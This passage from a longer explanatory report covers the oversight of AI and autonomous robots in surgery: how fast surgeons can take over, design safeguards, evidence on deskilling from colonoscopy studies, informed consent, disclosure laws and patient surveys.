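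Deciding whether to take over is harder when the robot can correct its own mistakes. If SRT-H made six corrections per procedure, a supervisor who intervened at every mistake would have taken over 48 times in the eight tests, each time unnecessarily. A supervisor who has watched the robot recover many times has good reason to wait, but will also wait when it does not recover. An unnecessary takeover is equivalent to rejecting a correct suggestion, and it can be risky if the surgeon grabs the controls halfway through a delicate movement.

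Regaining control also takes longer than pressing a button if the robot has moved the instruments while the surgeon's hands were elsewhere, because the hand controls must be realigned with the instruments. Any delay in the connection adds to this time. Liang and colleagues' humanoid moved about 156 milliseconds after the surgeon did, long enough for an instrument moving at 5 mm per second to travel another 0.8 mm.

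If the robot itself has failed, the surgeon has to continue without it. Axel Krieger, who led the work on SRT-H, told Science Friday that a supervising surgeon could always stop the robot and complete the procedure manually. To do that, the surgeon must have kept up the manual skill and be able to reach the patient. Liang and colleagues could reach the ducts by moving one robotic arm out of the way, but repositioning or recalibrating the humanoid typically took at least three minutes, a delay that is acceptable when nothing is bleeding.

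### What researchers have measured

Published measurements of how quickly surgeons take over from a robot are hard to find, so the 1.5 seconds above is not based on a surgical experiment. The SRT-H tests give no figure because nobody had to intervene. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, about 70% of which concerned guiding the endoscope. The studies generally measured workload, task time and ease of use. Most used physical models of the body, and the others used simulations or tissue outside the body. The review excluded another 41 studies because they did not report on human factors.

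A shorter task time or a lower workload does not show that a surgeon could take over safely. A lower workload may leave more attention for supervision, but it may also mean that the surgeon has stopped following what the robot does. Researchers could check this by stopping a simulated operation without warning and asking the surgeon which structures the robot has clipped. They could also make the robot err, then measure how long the surgeon takes to gain control and how far the robot moves before that.

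Research outside surgery suggests that experience affects when people intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a navigating robot that was set to fail at a known point. Novices intervened at significantly different times from intermediate and experienced operators. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall, while experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover. Such patience is reasonable with a robot that may free itself from a corner but could be dangerous with one operating next to a bile duct, so surgeons who know a robot well may need a firm rule about when to stop it.

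A warning could shorten the first stage. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) describes software that checks whether an instrument is breaking the safety limits for the current part of a task and could alert the surgeon before harm occurs. The early results were promising, but they came from a few trials of one task, with non-experts and without patients or animals. The warning would also have to arrive early enough. In the example above, an alarm 5 mm before the duct leaves one second, but the takeover takes 1.5 seconds.

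### Approval, stop controls and limits

Designers can reduce the need for a fast takeover in several ways, and each protects against a different failure.

| Safeguard | What it does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Makes the robot wait while the surgeon checks | The surgeon approves a wrong step, or the robot carries out a right one badly |
| Stop control | Halts the robot on a person's command | The command comes too late, or stopping halfway does harm |
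| Forbidden zone | Keeps the instrument out of a marked area | The zone is in the wrong place |
| Speed limit | Gives the surgeon more time for each millimetre | The surgeon does not notice the mistake at all |
| Force limit | Halts an instrument that pushes or pulls too hard | The harmful action needs no unusual force |

Approving each step puts the surgeon back in the loop for the decision, but not for the movement that follows. SRT-H already pauses for people to load clips and change tools, and those pauses would be natural times for approval. Five seconds of checking before each of its 17 steps would add less than a minute and a half. Approving every new instruction from the planner would be unworkable, since one arrives every three seconds. Even with time to check, the surgeon may accept a mistake, as often happened in Morais and colleagues' experiment with mock overlays.

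A stop control lets the surgeon halt the robot before working out what is wrong. In the illustrative example, leaving out the stages of understanding and deciding reduces the time to 0.8 seconds and the distance to 4 mm, plus the braking distance. Other people could have a stop control too. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* predicts that scrub nurses will supervise assistive robots, and a nurse beside the patient may see a problem that the surgeon at the console has missed. But the nurse could not finish the operation, and stopping does not always make the patient safe, because a half-closed clip may slip off and a bleeding vessel will continue to bleed.

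Forbidden zones work without anyone having to react. The software tracks the instrument's position and prevents it from crossing a boundary around, say, an artery. Such motion constraints can also guide a surgeon's own hand at Level 1. But the boundary is only as accurate as the registration or anatomy recognition used to place it. If the scan is 3.5 mm out of place, so is the boundary. If the software mislabels the two ducts, it will keep the scissors away from the cystic duct but not the main bile duct. The same error would then affect both the robot's plan and its safeguard, so the zone needs a source of information that the plan does not use.

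Designers can work out a speed limit from the space available:

highest safe speed = (distance to the structure − braking distance) / takeover time

With 3 mm to spare, a takeover time of 1.5 seconds and negligible braking distance, the robot's speed limit is 2 mm per second. The robot could move faster in open space and slow down near a duct. It could also slow down when the software's confidence is low, and Colan and colleagues list a study in which a robotic arm adjusted its speed in this way. Adjusting speed to confidence helps only with errors that the software makes at low confidence.

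A force limit helps keep a drill from pushing too hard or a grasper from tearing tissue. It can do little to prevent a cut in the wrong place, because scissors strong enough to cut the cystic duct are probably strong enough to cut the main bile duct.

### When human control makes an operation less safe

All these safeguards assume that a surgeon who takes over will improve matters. Laser surgery to correct sight is the clearest case against that assumption. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. One laser then cuts a flap in the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and another removes tissue underneath to reshape the cornea. *Surgery 4.0* describes the lasers as carrying out a programmed sequence under real-time supervision, with no one guiding them by hand.

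People are too slow and imprecise to control such a procedure from moment to moment. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react even to a simple signal they are expecting. If the eye shifts, a machine that tracks it can pause or adjust the beam before the surgeon has begun to respond. Requiring the surgeon to approve each pulse would make the procedure longer and give the eye more time to move. Steering the laser by hand would add tremor and errors of perception that the machine avoids. The surgeon can still stop the laser, but no one can then finish the reshaping by hand.

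The argument is strong where speed and fine perception are the main sources of error and the machine can measure everything it needs. It is weaker where the plan may turn out to be wrong during the operation. A surgeon can measure the cornea beforehand, but can see the anatomy around an inflamed gallbladder only while dissecting. Bone milling falls in between, because bone keeps its shape but the robot depends on a registration that, as Cho and colleagues warn, it typically does not check.

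Supporters of human oversight can reply that the surgeon remains in charge by approving the plan beforehand and reviewing the results. This changes the skills the surgeon needs. A machine that follows its instructions exactly will also follow wrong ones, so the surgeon must catch errors such as the left eye's measurements entered for the right. Lee and colleagues note that robots at Levels 2 and 3 already depend on the surgeon to review what they will do. They consider this perhaps adequate for current robots but doubt that it will be enough for more autonomous ones. A Level 4 robot changes its plan during the operation, and the surgeon cannot review those changes in advance.

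Reviewing results comes too late for the patient who has been harmed, but it can protect later patients if the hospital finds the fault. A single surgeon may not see enough cases to find it. If a machine goes wrong once in 1,000 operations, a surgeon who reviews 100 operations has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. Hospitals that use the same machine would have to pool their results, including the stops and takeovers that prevented an injury.

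## Keeping the skill to overrule the machine

When a surgeon overrides an AI system, the result depends on the surgeon's own judgement and technical skill. In an earlier example, a surgeon rejected 90 of 100 wrong suggestions. If that surgeon's own choices are right 95% of the time, four or five of those 90 cases still go wrong, compared with 18 if they are right 80% of the time.

Routine use of AI may weaken this skill. Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the task.

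### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper mainly about people who run industrial plants. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People lose manual skills they don't practise, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching may become inexperienced. But machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because people hardly ever step in. She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it manually, which their successors would not have done.

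*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) makes a similar argument about diagnosing bone marrow cancer in the laboratory. Pathologists who leave routine samples to software see less of the normal range of cells, and may gradually become worse at recognising when the software is wrong. In gallbladder surgery, a reliable overlay could spare the surgeon from working out the anatomy in hundreds of easy operations, but the surgeon would then have to do it unaided when the gallbladder is badly inflamed and the overlay fails.

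The risk is different for trained surgeons and trainees. A consultant who has removed 2,000 gallbladders may lose some skill but can probably recover part of it with practice. A trainee who has always seen the ducts highlighted in colour may never acquire that skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a trainee who receives continuous prompts may complete an operation without forming a lasting understanding of the anatomy, the order of the steps or how to manage a failure. This is also harder to detect than a consultant's decline, because a trainee may improve every year and still learn less than trainees did before AI.

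### The Polish colonoscopy study

The closest clinical evidence comes from endoscopy, not surgery. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. AI can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

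*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from about the last three months before the introduction with those from the three months after it. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to let the doctors get used to it.

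The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. However, the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost the same (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

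Three of the 19 were general surgeons, and their rate fell from 21.8% to 13.5%, but these figures rest on only 37 positive examinations. The published confidence interval excludes zero, apparently because of a stray minus sign. Recalculated from the counts, the interval runs from a fall of 18.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.4, so chance could explain the drop.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Busier doctors may also have searched less carefully, which Budzyń and colleagues could not check because they had no data on how long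 the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The results with the AI switched on also raise doubts. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had it, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In randomised trials, such software usually raises detection. A change in patients or workload would lower the rate both with and without AI, which fits these numbers rather well. A loss of skill would also fit, but only if it was large enough to offset the software's benefit.

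Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. A doctor who looks less carefully can still recognise an adenoma, and might recover quickly after a reminder. Sánchez treats the study as an early signal. He thinks it doesn't show that any loss lasts, occurs in other specialties, or has a cognitive rather than an organisational cause.

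### What later studies found

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both this study and the Polish one, so they do not come from rival groups. The Norwegian researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

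| Endoscopists | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The AI helped the less experienced endoscopists find polyps while they had it. Their detection rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the patients in the last phase were older and had different reasons for the examination. After adjustment, the odds of finding a polyp were practically the same as before the AI (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). The experienced group's detection rate hardly changed in any phase.

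Pedersen and colleagues offer a reasonable but untested explanation for the difference from the Polish result, which is timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so an effect that fades after the AI is gone could appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one.

The studies conflict less than they seem to, although *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls them inconsistent. For the experienced Norwegians, the odds ratio after AI was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial is therefore reassuring but does not rule out deskilling. The evidence is weaker still for the less experienced group, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That phase also began long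 after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, but doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years.

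No comparable study of surgeons seems to exist. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* states that nobody has yet established that AI erodes manual skill in heart surgery, but presents this as a plausible hazard. One likely reason for the lack of evidence is that few surgeons have used AI enough to lose skill. About four in five respondents to Badaloni and colleagues' survey had never used it while operating. The endoscopy results are most relevant to overlays, because finding a polyp and recognising a duct both require searching a camera image. They offer little guidance about autonomous robots, because doctors using the colonoscopy software still controlled the instrument themselves.

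### When AI teaches

AI can also improve surgeons' skills. A research group at West China Hospital in Chengdu developed SurgSmart, software that reports how long each step of a gallbladder operation took, how the surgeon divided the critical structures and how well they achieved the critical view of safety. *Impact of an AI-based laparoscopic cholecystectomy coaching program on the surgical performance* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's randomised trial of an AI-based coaching programme. According to the group's later paper, *An artificial intelligence-enhanced coaching mode*, the programme significantly improved both operative performance and patient safety among surgeons new to the operation. That is the developers' own summary, and the trial's affiliations include a technology company. The later paper also cites a coaching programme for pituitary surgery in which AI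 identified the steps of the operation and participants' performance improved.

A Canadian trial in *JAMA Surgery* tested how much the human teacher contributes. AJMC's *How the Human Touch Boosts AI Surgical Training* reports that 88 medical students practised brain surgery in a simulator. One group received feedback only from an AI tutor, another heard the AI's wording from a human instructor, and in the third an instructor used the AI's error signals to give each student personal advice. The students with personal advice scored higher on expertise and had a lower risk of surgical errors. The trial did not test surgeons or real operations, but the result suggests that AI is more useful for finding a mistake than for explaining it.

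In the Chengdu programme, the surgeon still has to find the duct while operating, and the software's report is used in coaching. An overlay that colours the duct in advance does the part of the task that the trainee needs to practise. The same overlay could be used for teaching if the trainee had to identify the duct before turning it on and then used the colours to check the answer.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes a simple test, which is whether performance persists after the guidance is removed. For trainees, the test also needs a comparison group:

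skill gained from AI = change in unaided score with AI training − change in unaided score without it

Suppose that trainees who use an overlay for a year raise their unaided score from 60 to 75, while trainees without one go from 60 to 85. The overlay group has improved, but by 10 points less than they would have without it. If they score 90 with the overlay on, their supervisors may believe that they have learned well with it.

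Many favourable results do not show whether clinicians keep any improvement once the AI is turned off. In the simulated pituitary operations in London, trainees scored higher with the AI running, which shows that it assisted them but not that they learned from it. The AI helped the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists find more polyps, but after adjustment none of the gain remained once it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues nevertheless recommend giving the AI to trainees and early-career doctors first, because they benefit most. That makes sense for today's patients, but trainees also have the most left to learn, and an AI that improves their results without improving their skill leaves them dependent on it.

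### Proposals for keeping the skill

Reviewers and commentators broadly agree that surgeons need some protection from deskilling. In a commentary accompanying *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi want safeguards so that surgeons can still develop the judgement to oversee autonomous systems. The specific proposals are mostly untested.

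The most obvious way to keep the skill is to operate regularly without the aid. If the aid works, this will injure some patients who would otherwise have been unharmed. Suppose that an overlay reduces bile duct injuries from 3 to 2 per 1,000 operations, and that a surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year switches it off for ten of them. That adds an average of one injury every 100 years for this surgeon, or ten a year among 1,000 such surgeons. For now the harm is hypothetical, because no study has shown that an overlay prevents these injuries.

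It is also uncertain whether occasional unaided practice would be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI was the cause, alternating between aided and unaided days did not prevent the decline. The Norwegian results could suggest that longer periods without AI work better, but nobody has compared the two schedules. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in a random order.

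A second proposal is to simulate failures. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* lists loss of navigation, corrupted data, incorrect prompts, a broken device, an emergency switch to open surgery, and disagreement between the software and what the surgeon finds. The drills endanger no patient and let surgeons practise events they might otherwise meet once in a career. They require simulator time, instructors and hours away from operating. Older randomised trials showed that simulator training can improve performance in real operations, but those trials did not involve failing AI. A simulator also cannot reproduce the pressure of a patient who is bleeding, and surgeons who know that a failure is coming will be more alert than usual.

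Training programmes could also require trainees to show that they can do the operation unaided before they use AI. This would directly address the failure to acquire a skill and give the programme a baseline for later comparison. But it would withhold AI from the surgeons who may need it most, so their patients would depend on close supervision in the meantime. The programme would also have to decide how much unaided experience is enough. The Norwegian trial included only endoscopists who had done at least 100 colonoscopies, but did not test whether 100 was the right number. No trial seems to have compared surgeons who learned unaided first with surgeons who had AI from the start.

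Finally, hospitals could periodically reassess surgeons with the AI switched off. Sánchez suggests such audits of unassisted competence but says the idea needs prospective validation. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* says the assessment should cover manual technique, conversion to open surgery, crisis management and decisions made without software. It describes a log of completed cases as insufficient, since a log shows how often a surgeon has operated but not how much of the work the software did.

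A decline in one doctor's unaided skill is hard to measure. A hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations by that doctor before the AI was introduced, and another 800 after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one. Complications are even less informative. Detecting a doubling of bile duct injuries from 0.3% to 0.6% would take about 7,800 gallbladder removals in each period, more than most surgeons perform in a career. Reassessment would therefore have to rely on experts scoring videos of unaided or simulated operations. This takes up senior surgeons' time, and experts disagree with one another, as they do about the critical view of safety.

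Software could do some of the scoring. In a 2026 feasibility study described in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, AI tracked surgeons' hand movements as they stitched and tied knots. Combined with the time taken and a conventional assessment, these movements helped predict how experienced the surgeons were. The review recommends using such scores for feedback but not yet for deciding who may operate, because a different camera angle or an unusual but sound technique could change the score.

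## What the patient is told and may decide

Patients cannot test whether their surgeon could overrule an AI system, and they may not even know that the surgeon will use one. The final-say rule gives authority to the surgeon, who exercises it while the patient is asleep. Its supporters call it human-centred because a surgeon can weigh what the patient wants, but the patient's own say comes earlier, in the consent conversation, when the surgeon explains the operation and the patient agrees, refuses or asks for something else. A surgeon who does not mention the AI in that conversation has decided for the patient whether to use it.

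### Consent for an operation with an overlay

A surgeon seeking consent ordinarily explains the procedure, its benefits and risks, and the reasonable alternatives. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) argue that AI complicates nearly every part of this explanation. Their advice can be summarized in five points. The right-hand column gives words a surgeon might use before removing a gallbladder with the help of an overlay.

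| What the patient should hear | What the surgeon might say |
|---|---|
| What the AI does in this operation | "I'll do the whole operation myself. A program will colour the tubes near your gallbladder on my screen, to help me tell the one I need to cut from the one I must leave alone." |
| Its particular risks | "It can colour the wrong tube or miss one, especially if the area is inflamed. If that misled me, I could injure your main bile duct, and you might need another operation. It also works from the camera video, so I'll tell you who keeps the recording." |
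| The alternative without it | "I can do the same operation with the colours off, as most surgeons do. Nobody has shown that the colours prevent injuries, so I can't promise that you'd be safer with them." |
| The surgeon's experience with it | "I've removed gallbladders for years, but I've only used this program for a few months." |
| How the surgeon will check and override it | "I'll decide which tube is which before I turn the colours on. If the program disagrees with me, I'll stop and look again." |

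The third point is the most awkward because Hashimoto and colleagues want surgeons to offer data on how the results might differ without the AI, and no such data exist for bile duct injuries. A patient may reasonably want the extra help or prefer not to be among the first to try it.

Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that patients may expect either an error-free operation or a dangerous machine, so the surgeon needs to find out what the patient has understood. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a 60-to-90-second consent routine for diagnostic AI that ends with patients explaining in their own words what the AI adds and what its limits are. That step would work well before surgery too. It could reveal, for example, that a patient has misunderstood the risk and believes the computer makes sure the surgeon cuts the right tube.

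Hashimoto and colleagues think that training in a system's known failures matters more than the number of times a surgeon has used it. They suggest certifying surgeons for individual AI tools, which would let a patient simply ask whether the surgeon is certified. If an uncertified surgeon did not disclose this and the patient was harmed, a court could find a breach of informed consent even if the surgeon had operated competently. But a certificate would be weak evidence that the surgeon can catch the tool's mistakes unless the examiners had tested that skill.

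A patient can easily refuse an overlay because the surgeon can switch it off, but one who refuses a robot may need a different surgeon, particularly if the first surgeon has lost the skill to operate without it.

### Explaining a system that nobody can inspect

*How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?* (Chappell and Teven, 2023, *AMA Journal of Ethics*) discusses an invented case. Ms A has severe swelling from fluid build-up after treatment for breast cancer. Her surgeon, Dr B, proposes to transplant tissue from her abdomen and recommends using an AI-assisted robot to collect it. The robot in the case is approved only for urology. Ms A worries that a machine will perform parts of the operation by itself, even with Dr B in the room.

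Chappell and Teven argue that not even the programmers can follow how such a system reaches its decisions, and that Dr B must tell the patient this. Dr B must also explain when the automated parts occur and what the surgeon will be doing during them. The alternatives include open surgery and surgery with the same robot without AI. Chappell and Teven add that true informed consent might be impossible because nobody has yet shown the procedure to be safe, and suggest that a review board might have to approve each case.

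Calling the system a "black box" is honest but does little to help Ms A decide. Patients accept general anaesthetics although scientists do not fully understand how they cause unconsciousness, because doctors have a long record of the results. Ms A has no such record for this system. Dr B could still tell her, without understanding the system's reasoning, what information it uses, which patients its developers tested it on, how often it failed and what happened next. If nobody has those figures, she needs to know that too.

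If a system is opaque, the surgeon may not know why it fails, and so may be unable to say whether it is likely to fail on this patient. Opacity matters even more when the AI recommends an operation, because a surgeon can check a coloured duct against the anatomy but may have no way to check a recommendation for an unusual and risky procedure. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that patients could challenge consent that rested on an opaque recommendation. A surgeon who can't give independent reasons for the operation should not recommend it.

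*Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of explainable AI in surgery, suggests that heat maps and similar displays could help surgeons explain an AI's output to patients. But explanations did not always help people in the earlier experiments spot the AI's errors, and patients have even less knowledge to judge an explanation by.

### Does the surgeon stay in control?

Hospitals may be tempted to reassure patients by telling them that a human is in control. *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from TMLT, an insurer of Texas doctors, includes a sample notice for radiology patients that says the AI "does not replace the radiologist, who is responsible for reading your images." The diagnostic consent routine also assures patients that "a human remains responsible for your care."

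Both sentences can be true, but a patient will probably take them to mean that a human will catch the AI's mistakes. In the experiment with mock overlays, surgeons accepted about six in ten wrong suggestions. "The surgeon stays in control" therefore correctly describes who holds the instruments but is misleading about how much protection that gives. The SAGES white paper warns surgeons about automation bias but leaves it out of the risks it lists for the consent discussion, which are biased recommendations, malfunctions and loss of privacy.

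With an overlay, the surgeon could more accurately say, "I make every cut, but the colours could mislead me, and I might not notice." The surgeon should add that the anatomy can mislead even without software. For a robot that acts by itself, the surgeon could say, "I can stop it, but perhaps not before it makes a mistake." Hearing this may put some patients off a useful tool. If good evidence shows that the tool makes the operation safer overall, the surgeon can tell them that too.

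### Where the law requires disclosure

Some laws require doctors to tell patients about AI, but not all of them cover software that a surgeon uses while the patient is unconscious.

| Law | When it requires disclosure | Does it cover a surgical overlay? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 1188, since September 2025 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | Unclear: it depends on whether labelling anatomy counts as diagnosis |
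| Texas House Bill 149, since January 2026 | AI plays a part in care (broad reading), or the patient interacts with AI (narrow reading) | Only on the broad reading |
| Italy's Law 132/2025, Article 7 | Whenever AI is used in a patient's care | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1), since August 2026 | The patient interacts directly with an AI system | Apparently not |

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* describes the Italian and EU rules. Sources differ on when Texas House Bill 149 requires that patients be told about AI. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reads the bill as covering AI in diagnosis or treatment, and TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law* also takes it to cover treatment. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes a narrower duty, for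 care in which the patient "interacts with" an AI system. Another law firm, Reed Smith, calls the wording "clunky" and expects the authorities to require notice that patients are interacting with AI. An anaesthetised patient does not interact with an overlay in any ordinary sense, so the narrower duty may not cover its use in surgery.

According to Holland & Knight, the Texas disclosure duty is meant to let patients make informed decisions, such as whether to go to another provider. But the law allows disclosure on the day of treatment, and the Texas Medical Association says a link to a web page can be enough. A patient who receives a link on the morning of surgery has little time to find another surgeon.

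Few other American states had such laws by the end of 2025. An American Medical Association overview lists Texas and Utah as having passed laws on AI in clinical care, while Illinois and Nevada had legislated only for mental or behavioural health. The law firm Phelps Dunbar advises health organisations in Louisiana to review how they inform patients.

Where no AI law applies, the ordinary duty of informed consent may still require doctors to disclose their use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* argues that doctors need not mention every background algorithm, but should generally tell patients when AI meaningfully influences diagnosis or the choice of treatment, or brings uncertainties that a reasonable patient would consider important. An overlay that could change where a surgeon cuts seems to meet that test, while software that schedules the operating theatre does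 not. Doctors may not meet this standard in practice. According to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, patients rarely learn that AI contributed to an ultrasound finding.

*The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, written for bowel surgeons in Britain and Ireland, says that AI agents can already hold the whole consent discussion with a patient. It also says that surgeons cannot delegate their duty to obtain consent.

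### What surgical patients want

Patients seem to want to know if AI will be involved in their surgery. In *Patient Perceptions of Robotic-Assisted Hip and Knee Arthroplasty Among Orthopaedic Outpatient Attendees*, a survey of 117 people at an Irish hospital, 87.2% wanted to be told beforehand if a robot would take part in their joint replacement. The survey was about robots, not AI in general. More than a third of respondents wrongly thought robotic surgery needed longer or additional incisions.

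Only 11.1% of respondents would have changed surgeon to get a robotic operation, and 85.5% would not. The survey had no question about changing surgeon to avoid a robot. If respondents are just as reluctant to do that, the right to go elsewhere will be of little use to them, and they will need the option of having the same surgeon operate without the robot.

For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, researchers at Vanderbilt University interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery. 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have an operation with a semi-autonomous robot, but only 14% were that willing if the robot controlled decisions that could cause disability. The paper gives two different figures, 43% and 46%, for the share who were that willing if the robot controlled the instruments.

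Among participants, 98% wanted to know how the surgeon would use the robot, 86% how experienced the team was, and 74% how the surgeon would deal with a failure. Some compared this with being told that a trainee will take part. One woman asked whether a surgeon who had relied on the robot would know how to finish the operation without it. Only about one in ten people invited took part, and the interviewers began by describing the robots' benefits, so the willingness figures may be too high.

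In *The OR black box in urology* (2026), Risch, Hügelmann and colleagues surveyed 316 patients at a hospital in Kiel, Germany. Among those who answered the questions about AI, 63.5% were confident in AI-assisted surgery for simple steps, 53.9% for complex steps and 55.2% for a full procedure. Older patients were more confident than younger ones, which the researchers had not expected. About 83% of the patients were men. The surgeons handed out the questionnaires, which may have encouraged favourable answers even though the responses were anonymous.

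*Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* (Lewis, Groarke and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2022 survey of 1,518 British adults about pathology, the laboratory diagnosis of disease. While 97.4% supported cancer diagnosis by a pathologist using AI, 59.8% did not support diagnosis by AI alone. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, which summarises earlier surveys, reports that people's comfort with medical AI depends on a physician supervising the final decision, and that they trust AI least in surgery.

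People who ask for supervision presumably believe it works. None of these surveys seems to have included information on how often surgeons accept wrong suggestions. Researchers could test patients' preferences better by giving them the error rates for a surgeon alone, a surgeon with AI and a supervised robot, and then asking them to choose.

### Surgeons' authority or patients' choice

A 2026 commentary in *JAMA Surgery* argued that surgeons must lead the governance of AI in the operating theatre. *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?* (Singer, 2026), a reply written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that governance should start with the patient's autonomy.

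According to Singer, the commentary warns that others are writing the rules without enough input from surgeons, and that neither American nor European rules clearly define "human oversight" for decisions that take seconds. It predicts that if surgeons do not lead, engineers, administrators and regulators will take over. Possible results include inconsistent training and a loss of surgical skill. Congdon quotes a complaint, apparently from the same commentary, that many surgical societies have no permanent contact with regulators, while developers and administrators are always present.

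The surgeons have a strong case on questions that a patient cannot settle alone, such as how close to the bile duct a robot may work before it must stop for approval, and how much unaided practice its supervisor needs. Patients in pain are poorly placed to negotiate these terms and cannot enforce them under anaesthetic. Common standards would also protect patients who have no time to compare hospitals. *Governance Framework for Safe and Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (2026), a consensus study, calls for clear frameworks to prevent inconsistent use and variation in the quality of care.

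Singer agrees that the rules are vague and that surgeons' knowledge is indispensable, but he doesn't want surgeons to be gatekeepers. Patients bear the risks, so he thinks they should be free to accept or decline AI and to choose between competing approaches. As an example of a profession protecting itself, he points to laws that restrict what nurse practitioners may do, often with little evidence that patients do better as a result. Surgeons who write the rules for autonomous robots would likewise be deciding how much of their own work a machine may take over. Singer would rely on clear liability, open reporting of results and failures, and independent evaluators who inform patients but cannot block a system.

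Singer's argument is most convincing when a machine has a good published record and outperforms surgeons, because a rule that protects the surgeon's authority could then leave the patient worse off. It is much less convincing for a new robot working beside the bile duct, where a mistake could be severe and the patient has no record to base a choice on. Professional standards could determine which systems are safe enough to offer, and patients could choose among those. He would still object if the standards kept a system from a patient who understood the risks and wanted it.

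One man in the Vanderbilt study preferred more automation because his operation was scheduled as about the fifth or sixth of the day, and a robot would not tire as a surgeon might. If a well-tested robot is available for his operation, his surgeon should tell him about it, even if the surgeon would rather operate by hand. Chappell and Teven advise surgeons to consider a referral when they are not comfortable performing the procedure a patient prefers. They have in mind patients who refuse AI, but the advice applies equally well to patients who want it. The advice does not oblige anyone to provide a robot that researchers have tested only on pig gallbladders.

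The man would also need to know that the tired surgeon might be supervising the robot and might be slow to stop it. Asking for the first operation of the day could serve him better. If he wanted the surgeon to promise not to overrule the machine, the surgeon might agree to follow the software's choice of implant size unless there was a specific reason not to, but could not promise to let a robot cut the wrong duct.

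## Who is answerable, and what the law and the hospital must provide

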